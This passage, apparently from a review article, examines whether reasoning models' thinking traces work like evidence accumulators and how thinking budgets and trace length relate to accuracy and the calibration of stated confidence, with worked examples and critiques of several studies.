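The researchers therefore examined gpt-oss-20b's internal activity during a game in which the evidence switched from favouring button C to favouring button A around round 11. At high effort, the activity began moving away from the pattern typical of choosing C in round 12, and it settled on the pattern for A from round 14. At low effort, it stayed close to the pattern for C throughout. The high-effort activity looks like a running state that follows the evidence, but this is only one game, and the researchers didn't alter the activity to see whether the choice would change.

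This game is closer to an accumulator than letter counting is, because each round brings a new, noisy result. But the results come only from pressing buttons, so another 5,000 tokens of thought between two presses would reveal no more colours. The time $t$ in the formulas would therefore be the number of button presses, not the number of tokens.

### Whether errors average out

Accumulator models assume that noise is independent from one moment to the next. In a reasoning trace, each step depends on the text before it, so an early mistake can affect every later step.

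*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) gives a rough idea of how closely errors are linked. The researchers took complete traces from five models on five sets of questions, prompted the model for a trial answer after every step, and found the first time three in a row matched. On average, that answer was wrong 64% of the time. Three independent attempts at a question with many possible answers would rarely produce the same wrong one, but consecutive trial answers are not independent because they follow nearly identical text. The first match may also come before the model has done most of its reasoning.

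Later steps do correct some errors, but not necessarily by averaging. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) describes a trace in which the model's trial answer was 998, with a confidence of 0.91. The model then found an omission in its reasoning, changed the answer to 1997/2 and kept it. In an average, the steps that led to 998 would still have counted in favour of 998, but here the model discarded them because it had found the mistake. A trace can therefore recover from an error faster than an accumulator would, but an error may also persist however long the model thinks.

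Repeated processing can also raise confidence without new information. *SanSi* (2026) describes a model that passes a question through the same layers several times instead of writing a trace. Its confidence kept rising after its answers stopped changing, even when they were wrong. Mean final confidence was 0.782 for wrong answers that never changed, slightly higher than the 0.763 for right answers that the model reached by revising an earlier answer.

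### Trace length and human response time

Problems that take people longer also take reasoning models more tokens, which seems to favour the analogy. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), de Varda and colleagues timed people on seven kinds of problem and counted the tokens in a model's reasoning traces on the same problems. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic was the least demanding for both. The ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, were the most demanding. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the correlation between human time and DeepSeek-R1's token count was 0.97 across kinds of problem and averaged 0.57 across problems of the same kind.

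The higher figure rests on only seven points. Some of the match could also come from problem length, since longer problems take more time to read. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), problem length correlated with people's response times at 0.67. After the researchers controlled for problem length, trace length still clearly tracked response time for GPT-OSS-120B.

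Hu and Wang also describe an objection by Vankov and colleagues, who found that GPT-OSS-120B wrote long traces even for sums like 2 + 2, and that changing its effort level had a negligible effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. Vankov and colleagues concluded that trace length may be a habit learned in training. However, Hu and Wang found that harder sums led to longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons, and that the match with human times was about the same at low, medium and high effort. But the effort level barely changed trace length on arithmetic and had modest effects on other tasks, so comparing effort levels is a weak test of what additional thinking does.

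Even a perfect match with human response times would not show that models accumulate evidence. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that human response times were related to the confidence of language models that predate reasoning models. A model can evidently be sensitive to what makes a problem slow for people without spending more time on that problem.

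### Going on and giving up

Trace length reflects both whether a model spends longer on harder problems and how it spends its effort once a problem has turned out to be hard. Wang (2026) separates the two in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*. To study the second, Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem, using the data of de Varda and colleagues and the larger human data sets behind them.

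On 400 ARC puzzles, the models' traces tended to be longer on puzzles that took people longer, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But on the same puzzle, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' traces were about 26% longer when they failed. Some people seem to have given up early, since the median number of changes to the grid was 16 in the quickest quarter of failed human attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter.

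Estimates for a set of intuitive reasoning problems showed the same pattern, although the human difference was not statistically clear. In the third set, on relations between things, successful attempts were instead longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately. A joint analysis reversed the result for the models, but each model had made only five to eight errors, so neither result is secure. Each model also attempted each problem only once, so all of Wang's figures for models compare different models on the same problem, not repeated attempts by one model.

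An accumulator with collapsing bounds or a varying drift could explain why the language models' failed attempts are longer. It explains less well why people abandon a puzzle, because someone who gives up hasn't gathered strong evidence for any answer.

Wang suggests a different stopping rule, on which it is worth continuing as long as

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \mid s_t\,] > \kappa .$$

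Here $V(s_t)$ is the value of giving the best answer available at time $t$, and $\kappa$ is the penalty for one more step. Under this rule, two solvers with equally strong evidence may stop at different times because one expects more benefit from further thought or has a smaller $\kappa$. Models might continue for too long if their training rewarded features of long answers as well as correctness.

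The extra text in the failed traces often seems to have added little. Compared with successful traces of the same length, failed traces on the ARC puzzles contained more expressions such as "wait" and "hmm", and failed traces on the relational problems repeated more of their own wording.

Models also keep reasoning after they reach the right answer. *Settle* (2026) reports trial answers taken throughout reasoning traces on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. In 84% to 88% of the traces, the model reached the right answer early and gave it at every later check. Depending on the model, half of these traces reached that point within the first 19% to 32% of their length. The researchers identified these points with the answer key, which the model didn't have, so it may have had good reason to keep checking. But *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) finds that models often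 continue when their confidence is already high and further reasoning brings little improvement on average.

Confidence and stopping are still somewhat linked. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) found that models gave a high probability to ending their thinking once they had written a line of reasoning in which they were confident throughout. Ordinary sampling, which picks one token at a time, often missed these short lines of reasoning. A model's choice to stop therefore carries some information about its state, but it doesn't mean that the model has just reached a fixed level of evidence, which is what the formulas for bounds assume.

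### Drift and diffusion in hidden states

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, applied drift-diffusion equations to language models directly. They recorded the hidden state of eight models at the end of each sentence of reasoning. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. They described its movement with

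$$dh = \mu(h)\,dt + B(h)\,dW ,$$

which has the same form as the equation for the evidence state in the drift diffusion model. They simplified the hidden states to 40 dimensions, which kept about half of the variation. A single linear rule predicted the next sentence's hidden state with an $R^2$ of 0.51. Allowing the rule to switch between four patterns of movement raised this to 0.68.

The similarity is only in the mathematics. Drift in Carson and Reisizadeh's equation is the predictable part of the movement from one sentence to the next, which could reflect the topic or the writing style rather than growing evidence for an answer. No direction of movement represents one answer over another, and no boundary ends the reasoning. Carson and Reisizadeh also say they did not train their model to predict final answers. Equations of this kind can describe almost anything that moves partly predictably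 and partly at random, including share prices.

A model would show evidence of accumulation if a quantity inside it rose with each step that favoured an answer, and predicted both which answer the model gave and when it stopped. In the button game, the activity of gpt-oss-20b partly fits this description because it followed the evidence towards an answer. But the number of rounds was fixed, so the game could not test whether this activity predicts when the model stops.

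### Calculating, remembering and checking

The analogy works best when a question supplies many separate pieces of evidence for the model to weigh, as with the letters and the buttons. The trace can then hold a running total, and it makes sense to ask how often a given total leads to a right answer. Even then, the relevant measure of time is how much evidence the model has gone through, not how many tokens it has written.

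Accumulator models are a poor fit for remembered facts. A language model that recalls the same false date five times while thinking has consulted one memory five times, so it has one piece of evidence, not five independent samples.

Calculation is different again, because its intermediate results are not weak pieces of evidence to be averaged. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can work out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. If every step has to be right and each has a 99% chance of being right, a calculation of 10 steps is right about 90% of the time and one of 100 steps about 37% of the time. A longer calculation may therefore deserve less confidence, as on the second view, but this is because it has more chances to go wrong. The accumulator formula would give the wrong size for the reduction.

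Checking an answer comes closer to gathering evidence, if the check is new. Suppose a model gets 80% of its multiplications right and tests an answer by comparing remainders after division by nine. A right answer always passes this test, and a random wrong one passes about one time in nine, so passing raises the probability that the answer is right to 97%. Running the same test twice more leaves the probability at 97%, but a model that counted each repetition as new evidence would put it at 99.97%.

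## Do larger thinking budgets improve or worsen calibration?

Yoon and colleagues conclude that thinking makes a language model's stated confidence more accurate. Mei and colleagues, Lacombe and colleagues, and Hiremath and Hiremath conclude that more thinking can make models overconfident. Much of this conflict arises because the researchers tested different things. Some compared thinking with little or no thinking, others compared a moderate amount with a lot, and Lacombe and colleagues didn't ask the model about its own answers.

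A larger thinking budget can change accuracy and confidence by different amounts, and the overconfidence gap depends on both:

$$\Delta\,\text{gap} = \Delta\,\text{mean confidence} - \Delta\,\text{accuracy}.$$

Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 75% while mean confidence rises from 80% to 85%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 20 points to 10, even though the model is more confident. If accuracy had stayed at 60%, the same rise in confidence would have widened the gap to 25 points.

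### Thinking compared with little or no thinking

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. They tested the models on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, two on general knowledge and four of multiple-choice questions on mathematics and other subjects. Both kinds of model were told to reason step by step, but the reasoning models wrote longer traces in which they tried alternatives and went back over their work.

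In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had the better expected calibration error (ECE), Brier score and AUROC. In the other three, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues attribute those exceptions to the multiple-choice format. The ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when their own answer was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the closest one.

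Higher accuracy doesn't explain the better calibration. On NonambigQA, one of the general-knowledge sets, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% of questions right and the ordinary GLM-4 got 64%. GLM-Z1 still had the lower ECE, 0.209 compared with 0.246.

Reasoning models have also had extra training, so comparing them with ordinary models doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. Qwen3 offers a fairer comparison because users can switch its thinking on or off. On TriviaQA, Yoon and colleagues report an ECE of 0.207 with thinking off and 0.063 with it on. But their tables give identical results for Qwen3 with thinking on and for a different model, QwQ, on all six sets of questions, so one model's results were probably copied by mistake. Leaving out one model's results would change the count to 27 of 30, which hardly weakens the general finding, but the Qwen3 results with thinking on may be wrong.

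Yoon and colleagues provide better evidence from experiments that changed the reasoning trace of a single model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In one experiment, they removed the whole trace. In another, they had GPT-4.1 delete the passages where the model explored alternatives or backtracked, which left only the parts that supported its final answer.

| Trace available to the model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
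|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.150 | 46% | 0.359 |
| Only the parts supporting the answer | 73% | 0.161 | 50% | 0.341 |
| Full trace | 73% | 0.042 | 49% | 0.195 |

The one-sided trace, which lacked the passages that raised doubts, gave the same accuracy as the full trace, but calibration was about as bad as with no trace. The full trace's calibration benefit therefore came mainly from those passages. This is consistent with the model's stated confidence depending partly on how much disagreement its own text contains.

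Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when Yoon and colleagues showed them three example traces from a reasoning model. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, while its accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. So this style of thinking can improve a model's calibration even if the model wasn't trained as a reasoning model.

Yoon and colleagues also found that calibration generally improved from the beginning of a trace to its end, although Qwen3's ECE showed no steady trend. When they added "Wait" to the end of finished traces to make the models continue thinking, calibration did not reliably improve further.

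### From low effort to high effort

Mei and colleagues tested the effect of more thinking on reasoning models by running o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high effort and averaging the two models' results. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several implicit steps, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, which contains difficult short factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

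More reasoning effort improved both accuracy and calibration on average across the paper's five question sets. The abstract's claim that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, however, holds for SimpleQA but not for GPQA.

Mei and colleagues found some further evidence for their warning when they combined all the question sets. As effort increased, a larger share of answers had a confidence between 85% and 100%, but accuracy fell in part of that range. For example, answers with a confidence of 90% to 95% were right less often at high effort. The combined figures don't show whether this happened on every kind of question or mainly on SimpleQA.

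Later experiments on numerical estimates also give mixed results. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* tested nine reasoning models on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. The models' 95% ranges widened at higher reasoning effort but did not contain the true value significantly more often. More effort did improve some models' estimates. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium and 37% at high.

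*QuantSightBench* (2026) tested forecasts of future quantities and found that more thinking effort generally made the predicted ranges both narrower and better calibrated. The improvement was modest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and minimal for GPT-5.1. For models that were already good at forecasting, more thinking tended to narrow the ranges without necessarily making them contain the true value more often.

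These two tests measure calibration by the width of a range, whereas Mei and colleagues asked for the probability that an answer was right. A model can become more cautious by one measure and not the other. Still, the tests together make it unlikely that higher effort affects calibration the same way in all models and tasks.

### Missing answers

Changing the budget can also change which questions a model answers. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable answer to 88.8% of questions at low effort, because it used its entire 2,000-token budget for thinking. At high effort, with 16,000 tokens, it answered all of them.

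The model's usable answers had a median error of 5.9% at low effort and 24.2% at high effort. This fourfold difference may not mean that more thinking made the estimates worse, because the few questions the model answered at low effort were probably the easy ones. A fair comparison would use only questions answered at both levels, or count missing answers as failures.

Mei and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem, in the opposite direction. Their models failed to follow the required answer format more often at higher effort, especially on GPQA. If these failures were mostly on hard questions, excluding them would make high effort look better than it was.

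A model may also answer more questions when it thinks longer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. More thinking did not consistently improve accuracy or reduce the number of invented answers. When that number changed, it was largely because the model answered more or fewer questions. If a study of stated confidence leaves out refusals, a change in how often the model answers could look like a change in calibration.

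### Looking only at wrong answers, or only at right ones

Mei and colleagues also examined questions that a model got wrong at low, medium and high effort. On these questions, o3-mini's ECE rose by 7 percentage points between low and high effort, and Claude's rose by 2. They conclude that more reasoning reinforces mistaken thinking.

This analysis is misleading because it includes only wrong answers. Accuracy is therefore zero at every effort level, and ECE equals the mean confidence. Any rise in confidence counts as worse calibration, even if the model is perfectly calibrated over all its answers.

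Suppose a model answers 100 questions. With a small thinking budget, it gives every answer 60% confidence and gets 60 right. With a large budget, it gives every answer 80% confidence, gets the same 60 right and corrects 20 of its errors. Its ECE over all 100 answers is zero with both budgets. But on the 20 questions it gets wrong both times, its confidence rises from 60% to 80%, so an analysis of those questions alone would show ECE rising from 0.60 to 0.80.

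Looking only at right answers can also make a model seem better calibrated than it is. On the 60 questions that this model got right both times, ECE fell from 0.40 to 0.20. But its confidence is no better at distinguishing these questions from the others, since it is still the same for every answer.

Higher confidence in wrong answers is still concerning when accuracy hasn't risen to justify it, and the SimpleQA figures for all answers already show this problem. Mei and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a similar pattern in people, who became more confident when they had more time to think, even when their answers stayed the same.

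Jurayj and colleagues found that R1-32B's confidence in its correct answers to AIME mathematics problems rose as its thinking budget grew. They measured confidence by the probability of the answer's tokens instead of using a stated confidence. Like a rise in confidence on wrong answers, this finding alone can't show whether calibration improved or worsened, but the researchers also tested whether the confidence was useful for deciding when to answer.

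### Answering only when confident

Jurayj and colleagues let the model answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95. With a threshold of 0, the model answered every question, and accuracy rose with the thinking budget. With a threshold of 0.95, it answered few questions on small budgets but got nearly all of those right. On larger budgets it answered more questions, but a smaller share of its answers were right.

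A larger thinking budget can lower a model's accuracy on the questions it answers and still raise its total score. Suppose a model answers 4 of 30 questions on a small budget and gets all 4 right. On a large budget, it answers 20 and gets 17 right. If each right answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts one, the score rises from 4 to 14, even though accuracy falls from 100% to 85%.

Whether to answer depends on the cost of a mistake. If a wrong answer loses $r$ points and the probability of being right is $q$, the average score from answering is

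$$q-r(1-q).$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $r$ points, and staying silent earns 0. If an answer has probability $q$ of being correct, answering is better than staying silent when $q > r/(1+r)$. This threshold is 50% when $r=1$ and about 95% when $r=20$, the highest penalty that Jurayj and colleagues considered. For a given penalty, a well-calibrated model could use the same threshold at every thinking budget, since its confidence would already reflect any effect of the extra thinking.

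In the invented example, answers that pass a 95% confidence threshold on the large budget are right only 85% of the time, or 17 times out of 20. If a user gains one point for each correct answer and loses one for each mistake, those 20 answers would earn 17 − 3 = 14 points. If each mistake loses 20 points instead, the total would be 17 − 60 = −43.

When a wrong answer lost one point, both models that Jurayj and colleagues tested, R1-32B and s1-32B, scored much higher if they answered only when their confidence was at least 0.95. The two models had similar accuracy when they had to answer every question, but R1-32B scored much better than s1-32B on large thinking budgets when they could decline, because its confidence was more useful for choosing which questions to answer. The test included only 30 problems, so it gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect.

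### The lock-in hypothesis

Hiremath and Hiremath propose a reason more thinking might cause overconfidence. In their lock-in hypothesis, a model makes an early guess and then writes reasoning that supports it. The model becomes more confident as this reasoning accumulates, but its answer doesn't change.

They measure the support by the share of tokens in the trace that favour the first guess, $h_0$:

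$$C_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbf{1}[\text{token } i \text{ supports } h_0].$$

They assume that each supporting token makes later tokens at least as likely to support the guess, so the expected value of $C_t$ never falls as the trace gets longer. They also assume that stated confidence rises with $C_t$ and that correctness depends only on whether the first guess was right.

Suppose 60% of a model's first guesses are right, and thinking longer raises its confidence but not its accuracy. If its confidence rises from 70% to 95%, its overconfidence grows from 10 to 35 points. If its confidence started at 50% instead, calibration would improve until confidence reached 60%, then worsen.

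A locked-in error depends on the first guess in a particular trace, so a new attempt might avoid it, whereas a model would repeat a persistent error even if it started again. Comparing fresh attempts with longer traces could therefore help to tell the two apart.

Hiremath and Hiremath tested the idea on 47 trick questions, such as the syllogism that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong both with and without a short explanation. The table shows their results for that model. Mean confidence is the sum of the reported accuracy and gap.

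| Instruction | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46% | 95% | +0.49 | 0.044 |
| Write two or three sentences | 73% | 98% | +0.25 | 0.104 |
| Work step by step | 65% | 99% | +0.34 | 0.050 |
| Try several approaches and check | 74% | 98% | +0.25 | 0.015 |

All four reported ECE values are impossible, because ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. At the heaviest level of reasoning, mean confidence was 0.984 and accuracy was 0.739, so ECE must be at least 0.245, but the reported value is 0.015.

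The gap between confidence and accuracy was largest when the model answered directly and half as large at the heaviest reasoning level. This does not fit the paper's title, which says that reasoning budgets "induce overconfidence". Between those two levels, accuracy rose by 28 points and confidence by 3. If the first guess had fixed every answer, as in the simplest version of lock-in, accuracy would not have risen.

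The gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 0.25 with the short explanation to 0.34 with the step-by-step solution, almost entirely because accuracy fell. The researchers estimate that they had only about 40 to 50 usable answers per budget, which gives accuracy a standard error of about seven points. The eight-point drop in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

Only 42% of replies were usable, and Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that uncertain replies may have been more likely to be excluded. That would make the model look more confident than it was. Its confidence was also already 95% without reasoning, so it had little room to rise. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether thinking increases confidence in wrong answers.

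### Other evidence on lock-in

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a model's earlier text can increase its commitment to an answer. Models that process images and text answered a question, then reasoned further and answered again with all their earlier reasoning and answers still in their context. After one such round, the probability of the answer's tokens was close to 100%, but the models did not become more accurate.

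In the same study, models gave higher probabilities to answers that their traces mentioned more often, including wrong answers. But token probability can rise simply because a model is copying an answer it has just written, so this result doesn't show that the model would state higher confidence if asked.

Yoon and colleagues came closer to testing stated confidence by editing reasoning traces. When they removed objections and alternatives, calibration became much worse but accuracy did not fall. The lock-in hypothesis would predict this for a trace that only supports the model's first guess. Natural traces sometimes consider other answers, which can lower the model's confidence or lead it to change its answer.

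Longer thinking can still produce one-sided traces. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* describes cases in which models repeatedly supported a wrong first answer with invented details. This is the behaviour Hiremath and Hiremath had in mind, but these cases don't show how often it happens or how much confidence rises.

*Beyond Calibration* compared stated confidence before and after reasoning, and its results count against lock-in as a general explanation. For answers that the researchers classified as hallucinations, mean confidence fell from 0.837 to 0.758. Those answers were wrong, so the models were still far too confident after reasoning, but most of that overconfidence was there before they began to reason.

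### Confidence in something other than the answer

Lacombe and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident as its thinking budget grew. The model guessed whether climate scientists had assigned low, medium, high or very high confidence to each of 300 statements. The researchers scored these levels from 0 to 3 and compared the model's average with the scientists' average.

Lacombe and colleagues found that the model became more overconfident with a larger thinking budget. Its average stated confidence was 6% too high with no thinking and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. On a similar test about whether substances cause cancer, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% as the budget rose to 320 tokens.

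But the model did not report its confidence in its guesses. If it labels a statement "high" when the scientists chose "medium", it has overestimated the scientists' confidence, though it might have reported low confidence in its own guess if asked. The experiment shows that thinking can push answers in a particular direction, but it doesn't show that thinking increases stated confidence in those answers.

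Larger thinking budgets did not consistently improve accuracy. On the climate statements, accuracy was 41.7% with no thinking, peaked at 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The initial improvement was ten statements out of 300, which could be chance. On the cancer test, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to think, and did not recover.

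Later papers have cited the study for claims it did not test. For example, *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* cites it as evidence that long reasoning increases confidence in wrong intermediate hypotheses. Lacombe and colleagues did not measure the model's intermediate hypotheses or its confidence in them.

Calibration must be measured differently when a question has many solutions. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, asked models to find every valid course timetable, or every group of numbers with a given sum. The model then gave a confidence from 0 to 100, which the researchers compared with recall, the share of all valid solutions that the model had found.

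Models that reasoned briefly had an ECE above 0.78, because they found few solutions but were very confident. Models that reasoned at length had a lower ECE, though still above 0.56 for the open-weight models. Two of the three comparisons were between different models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, so extra thinking was not the only difference.

Recall is also hard to compare with stated confidence. If a model finds four of ten solutions and all four are valid, its recall is 40%. A confidence of 95% is reasonable if it means that those four are valid, but far too high if it means that the list is complete. Confidence that a list is complete is calibrated if it matches how often lists given that confidence contain every solution, not their average recall.

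The experiment by Guan and colleagues shows how longer thinking can sensibly reduce confidence. They stopped models after different numbers of rounds of reflection. With more rounds, the models found more solutions but became less confident. Each new solution shows that the earlier list was incomplete, so the model has reason to suspect that it has missed others.

Longer traces also went with lower confidence. This is weaker evidence for the effect of a budget, because the models could produce longer traces on problems that were harder for them. The experiment with rounds of reflection avoids much of this problem because the researchers chose when to stop.

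The same amount of extra computation can go into separate attempts instead of one long trace. When Guan and colleagues combined 32 attempts by Qwen3-8B at each timetable problem, recall rose from 10% to 50%. They weighted confidence by how often each solution appeared, and ECE fell from 0.77 to 0.64, though the model was still badly miscalibrated by their measure.

### Asking a model to criticise its own reasoning

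Extra thinking might be more useful if the model used it to look for mistakes. Mei and colleagues tested this by giving a model's reasoning trace and answer to a fresh copy of the model, which stated a new confidence without changing the answer.

In one example, the question was when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. The model guessed 1961 from rough biographical details and stated 75% confidence. The right answer was 1969. When the fresh copy had to look for flaws in the reasoning, it identified the date as a guess and lowered the confidence to 20%.

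The researchers tried a neutral prompt and two critical prompts that asked for flaws, only one of which included the original confidence. On average, the neutral prompt made ECE slightly worse, while both critical prompts improved it. The improvement was largest on SimpleQA, where the models had been most overconfident.

Asking for criticism improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more confident and less well calibrated. The share of Claude's answers with a confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

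Even when ECE falls, the model may not have found its mistakes. If a model is 30 points too confident on every answer, subtracting 20 points from every confidence score will improve its calibration without any criticism. On StrategyQA, which was easier, the critical prompt that left out the original confidence made average ECE slightly worse, as a general reduction in confidence might do. AUROC would help show whether the model had found its mistakes or only lowered its confidence, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves AUROC unchanged, but Mei and colleagues did not report it.

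When Yoon and colleagues removed the passages in which R1-Distill-Qwen-32B assessed its own confidence, AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.763 on TriviaQA and from 0.749 to 0.718 on NonambigQA. ECE got slightly worse on TriviaQA and slightly better on NonambigQA. Thinking explicitly about confidence therefore helped the model a little in telling right answers from wrong ones, but reasoning about the question mattered much more for calibration.

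### Does calibration worsen when accuracy levels off?

Mei and colleagues suggest that more thinking improves calibration while accuracy is still rising and worsens it once accuracy has levelled off. This explains the difference between GPQA and SimpleQA, but the explanation came from those results, so it has to be tested in other experiments.

The table separates changes in accuracy from changes in confidence. The mean confidence figures for GPQA and NonambigQA are estimates. They assume the models were overconfident at every confidence level, so that the overconfidence gap equals ECE. The GPQA estimate also treats the changes on that benchmark as percentage points.

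| Test | Comparison | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues, GPQA | Low to high effort | +11 points | +5 points | −6 points |
| Yoon and colleagues, NonambigQA | No trace to full trace | +3 points | −13 points | −16 points |
| Hiremath and Hiremath, trick questions | No reasoning to heavy reasoning | +28 points | +3 points | −25 points |

On GPQA and the trick questions, calibration improved because accuracy rose faster than confidence. This can happen even if a model's stated confidence doesn't reflect which answers improved. For example, a model that always states 90% will be better calibrated at 80% accuracy than at 60%. Mei and colleagues found that ECE was generally lower on question sets where accuracy was higher, with a correlation of −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and −0.69 for Claude. They acknowledge that a model with constantly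 high confidence would produce this pattern.

Rising accuracy improves calibration only if the model is overconfident to begin with. Michael and colleagues found that models tend to be underconfident on easy questions. If a model always states 88% confidence and extra thinking raises its accuracy from 90% to 96%, its expected calibration error (ECE) grows from 0.02 to 0.08.

NonambigQA is the clearest exception to the explanation. Accuracy barely rose, but calibration improved a lot because the model became less confident. SimpleQA also contains short factual questions on which thinking adds little accuracy, but calibration worsened there. The two experiments used different models and confidence prompts. Yoon and colleagues also started with no trace, while Mei and colleagues started with a model that was already thinking. "Wait" did not bring reliable gains, which suggests that the starting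 point matters, but no experiment has separated these causes.

Discrimination can improve even when ECE does not. When Yoon and colleagues tracked Qwen3's stated confidence through its reasoning traces on TriviaQA, AUROC rose steadily, while ECE showed no consistent trend. More thinking may therefore help a user choose which answers to check, even if the confidence numbers still need correcting.

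Accuracy also levels off at different points for different questions. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that extra thinking became counterproductive at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and about 8,000 on hard ones. At 4,000 tokens, average accuracy on a test with both kinds of problem could still be rising while further thinking was already harming the easy answers. A single calibration figure for the whole test would hide this difference.

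An effort level also doesn't show whether accuracy has levelled off. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna rose from 76% at low effort to 95% at high effort and 97% at the next level. GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy rose only from 90% at low effort to 92% at high effort. If both models' mean confidence rose by ten points between low and high effort, GPT-5.6-luna would become less overconfident and GPT-5.6-terra more overconfident.

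## Is a long answer a sign of a hard question?

A language model that decides when to stop thinking takes longer on some questions than others, even when its thinking budget stays the same. On the second view, its slower answers deserve less confidence, because slow progress suggests a hard question. Language models are wrong more often after long reasoning traces, and they also tend to state less confidence after them, but in at least some models confidence doesn't fall far enough.

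### Longer traces, lower accuracy

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, examined the length of reasoning traces on about 1,700 science questions. The models had up to 32,000 tokens for each reply, so the limit usually didn't determine where a trace ended. Answers with longer traces were less accurate and had lower stated confidence, and confidence fell most in DeepSeek-R1.

Expected calibration error (ECE) changed little with length up to 10,000 tokens, which suggests that confidence fell about as fast as accuracy. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was still poorly calibrated. Its ECE was 0.352 on the larger set of questions, so it was probably far too confident after both short and long traces. Beyond 10,000 tokens, ECE rose modestly in the smaller models but stayed lower in DeepSeek-R1, probably because DeepSeek-R1's confidence dropped more.

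Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how well the length of a reasoning trace separates right answers from wrong ones. Treating shorter traces as more likely to be right gave AUROCs between 0.757 and 0.965 on competition mathematics, where the model must produce its own answer, and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions.

Guessing is one reason for the lower figures. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% right on a science test with four options per question. If it knew a share $K$ of the answers and guessed the rest at random, then $K + (1-K)/4 = 0.386$, so $K$ is about 18%. More than half of its right answers would then be lucky guesses, and no one could tell them from unlucky guesses using the trace.

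Length is also weak evidence about any single answer. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but that the lengths of the two groups overlapped substantially. The pattern can also reverse. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), the longest quarter of Claude Opus 4.5's traces scored 0.58 on a measure of accuracy, and the shortest quarter scored 0.50.

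Answers also don't keep getting longer as questions get harder. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) compares two models that wrote longer answers as easy questions became somewhat harder, but did not consistently do so among hard questions. A question may therefore have been too hard for the model even if the answer is of ordinary length.

### Different questions and repeated attempts

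A trace can be long because the question is hard, or because the model took a longer route on that attempt. Longer traces can be more accurate in one case and less accurate in the other. In the following made-up example, a model attempts an easy question and a hard question 100 times each.

| Question | Short traces | Short traces that are right | Long traces | Long traces that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
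| Easy | 80 | 64 (80%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Hard | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| Both | 100 | 68 (68%) | 100 | 42 (42%) |

On each question, long traces are right ten percentage points more often than short ones. Overall, they are right much less often, because most of them come from the hard question.

The effect a long trace should have on confidence therefore depends on what other information the model has. If its only information is that the trace is long, its confidence should be 42%. If it already has the information that this is the hard question, its confidence should be 28% before accounting for length and 30% afterwards. The second view's reason for lowering confidence no longer applies once the difficulty is known.

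Wang found this kind of reversal in people solving ARC puzzles. Successful attempts at the same puzzle took longer than failed ones, but puzzles that more people solved took less time. According to the fitted slopes, a puzzle that everyone solved would take about 42% less time than one that nobody solved. The two tendencies almost cancelled out, so successful and failed attempts took about the same time overall.

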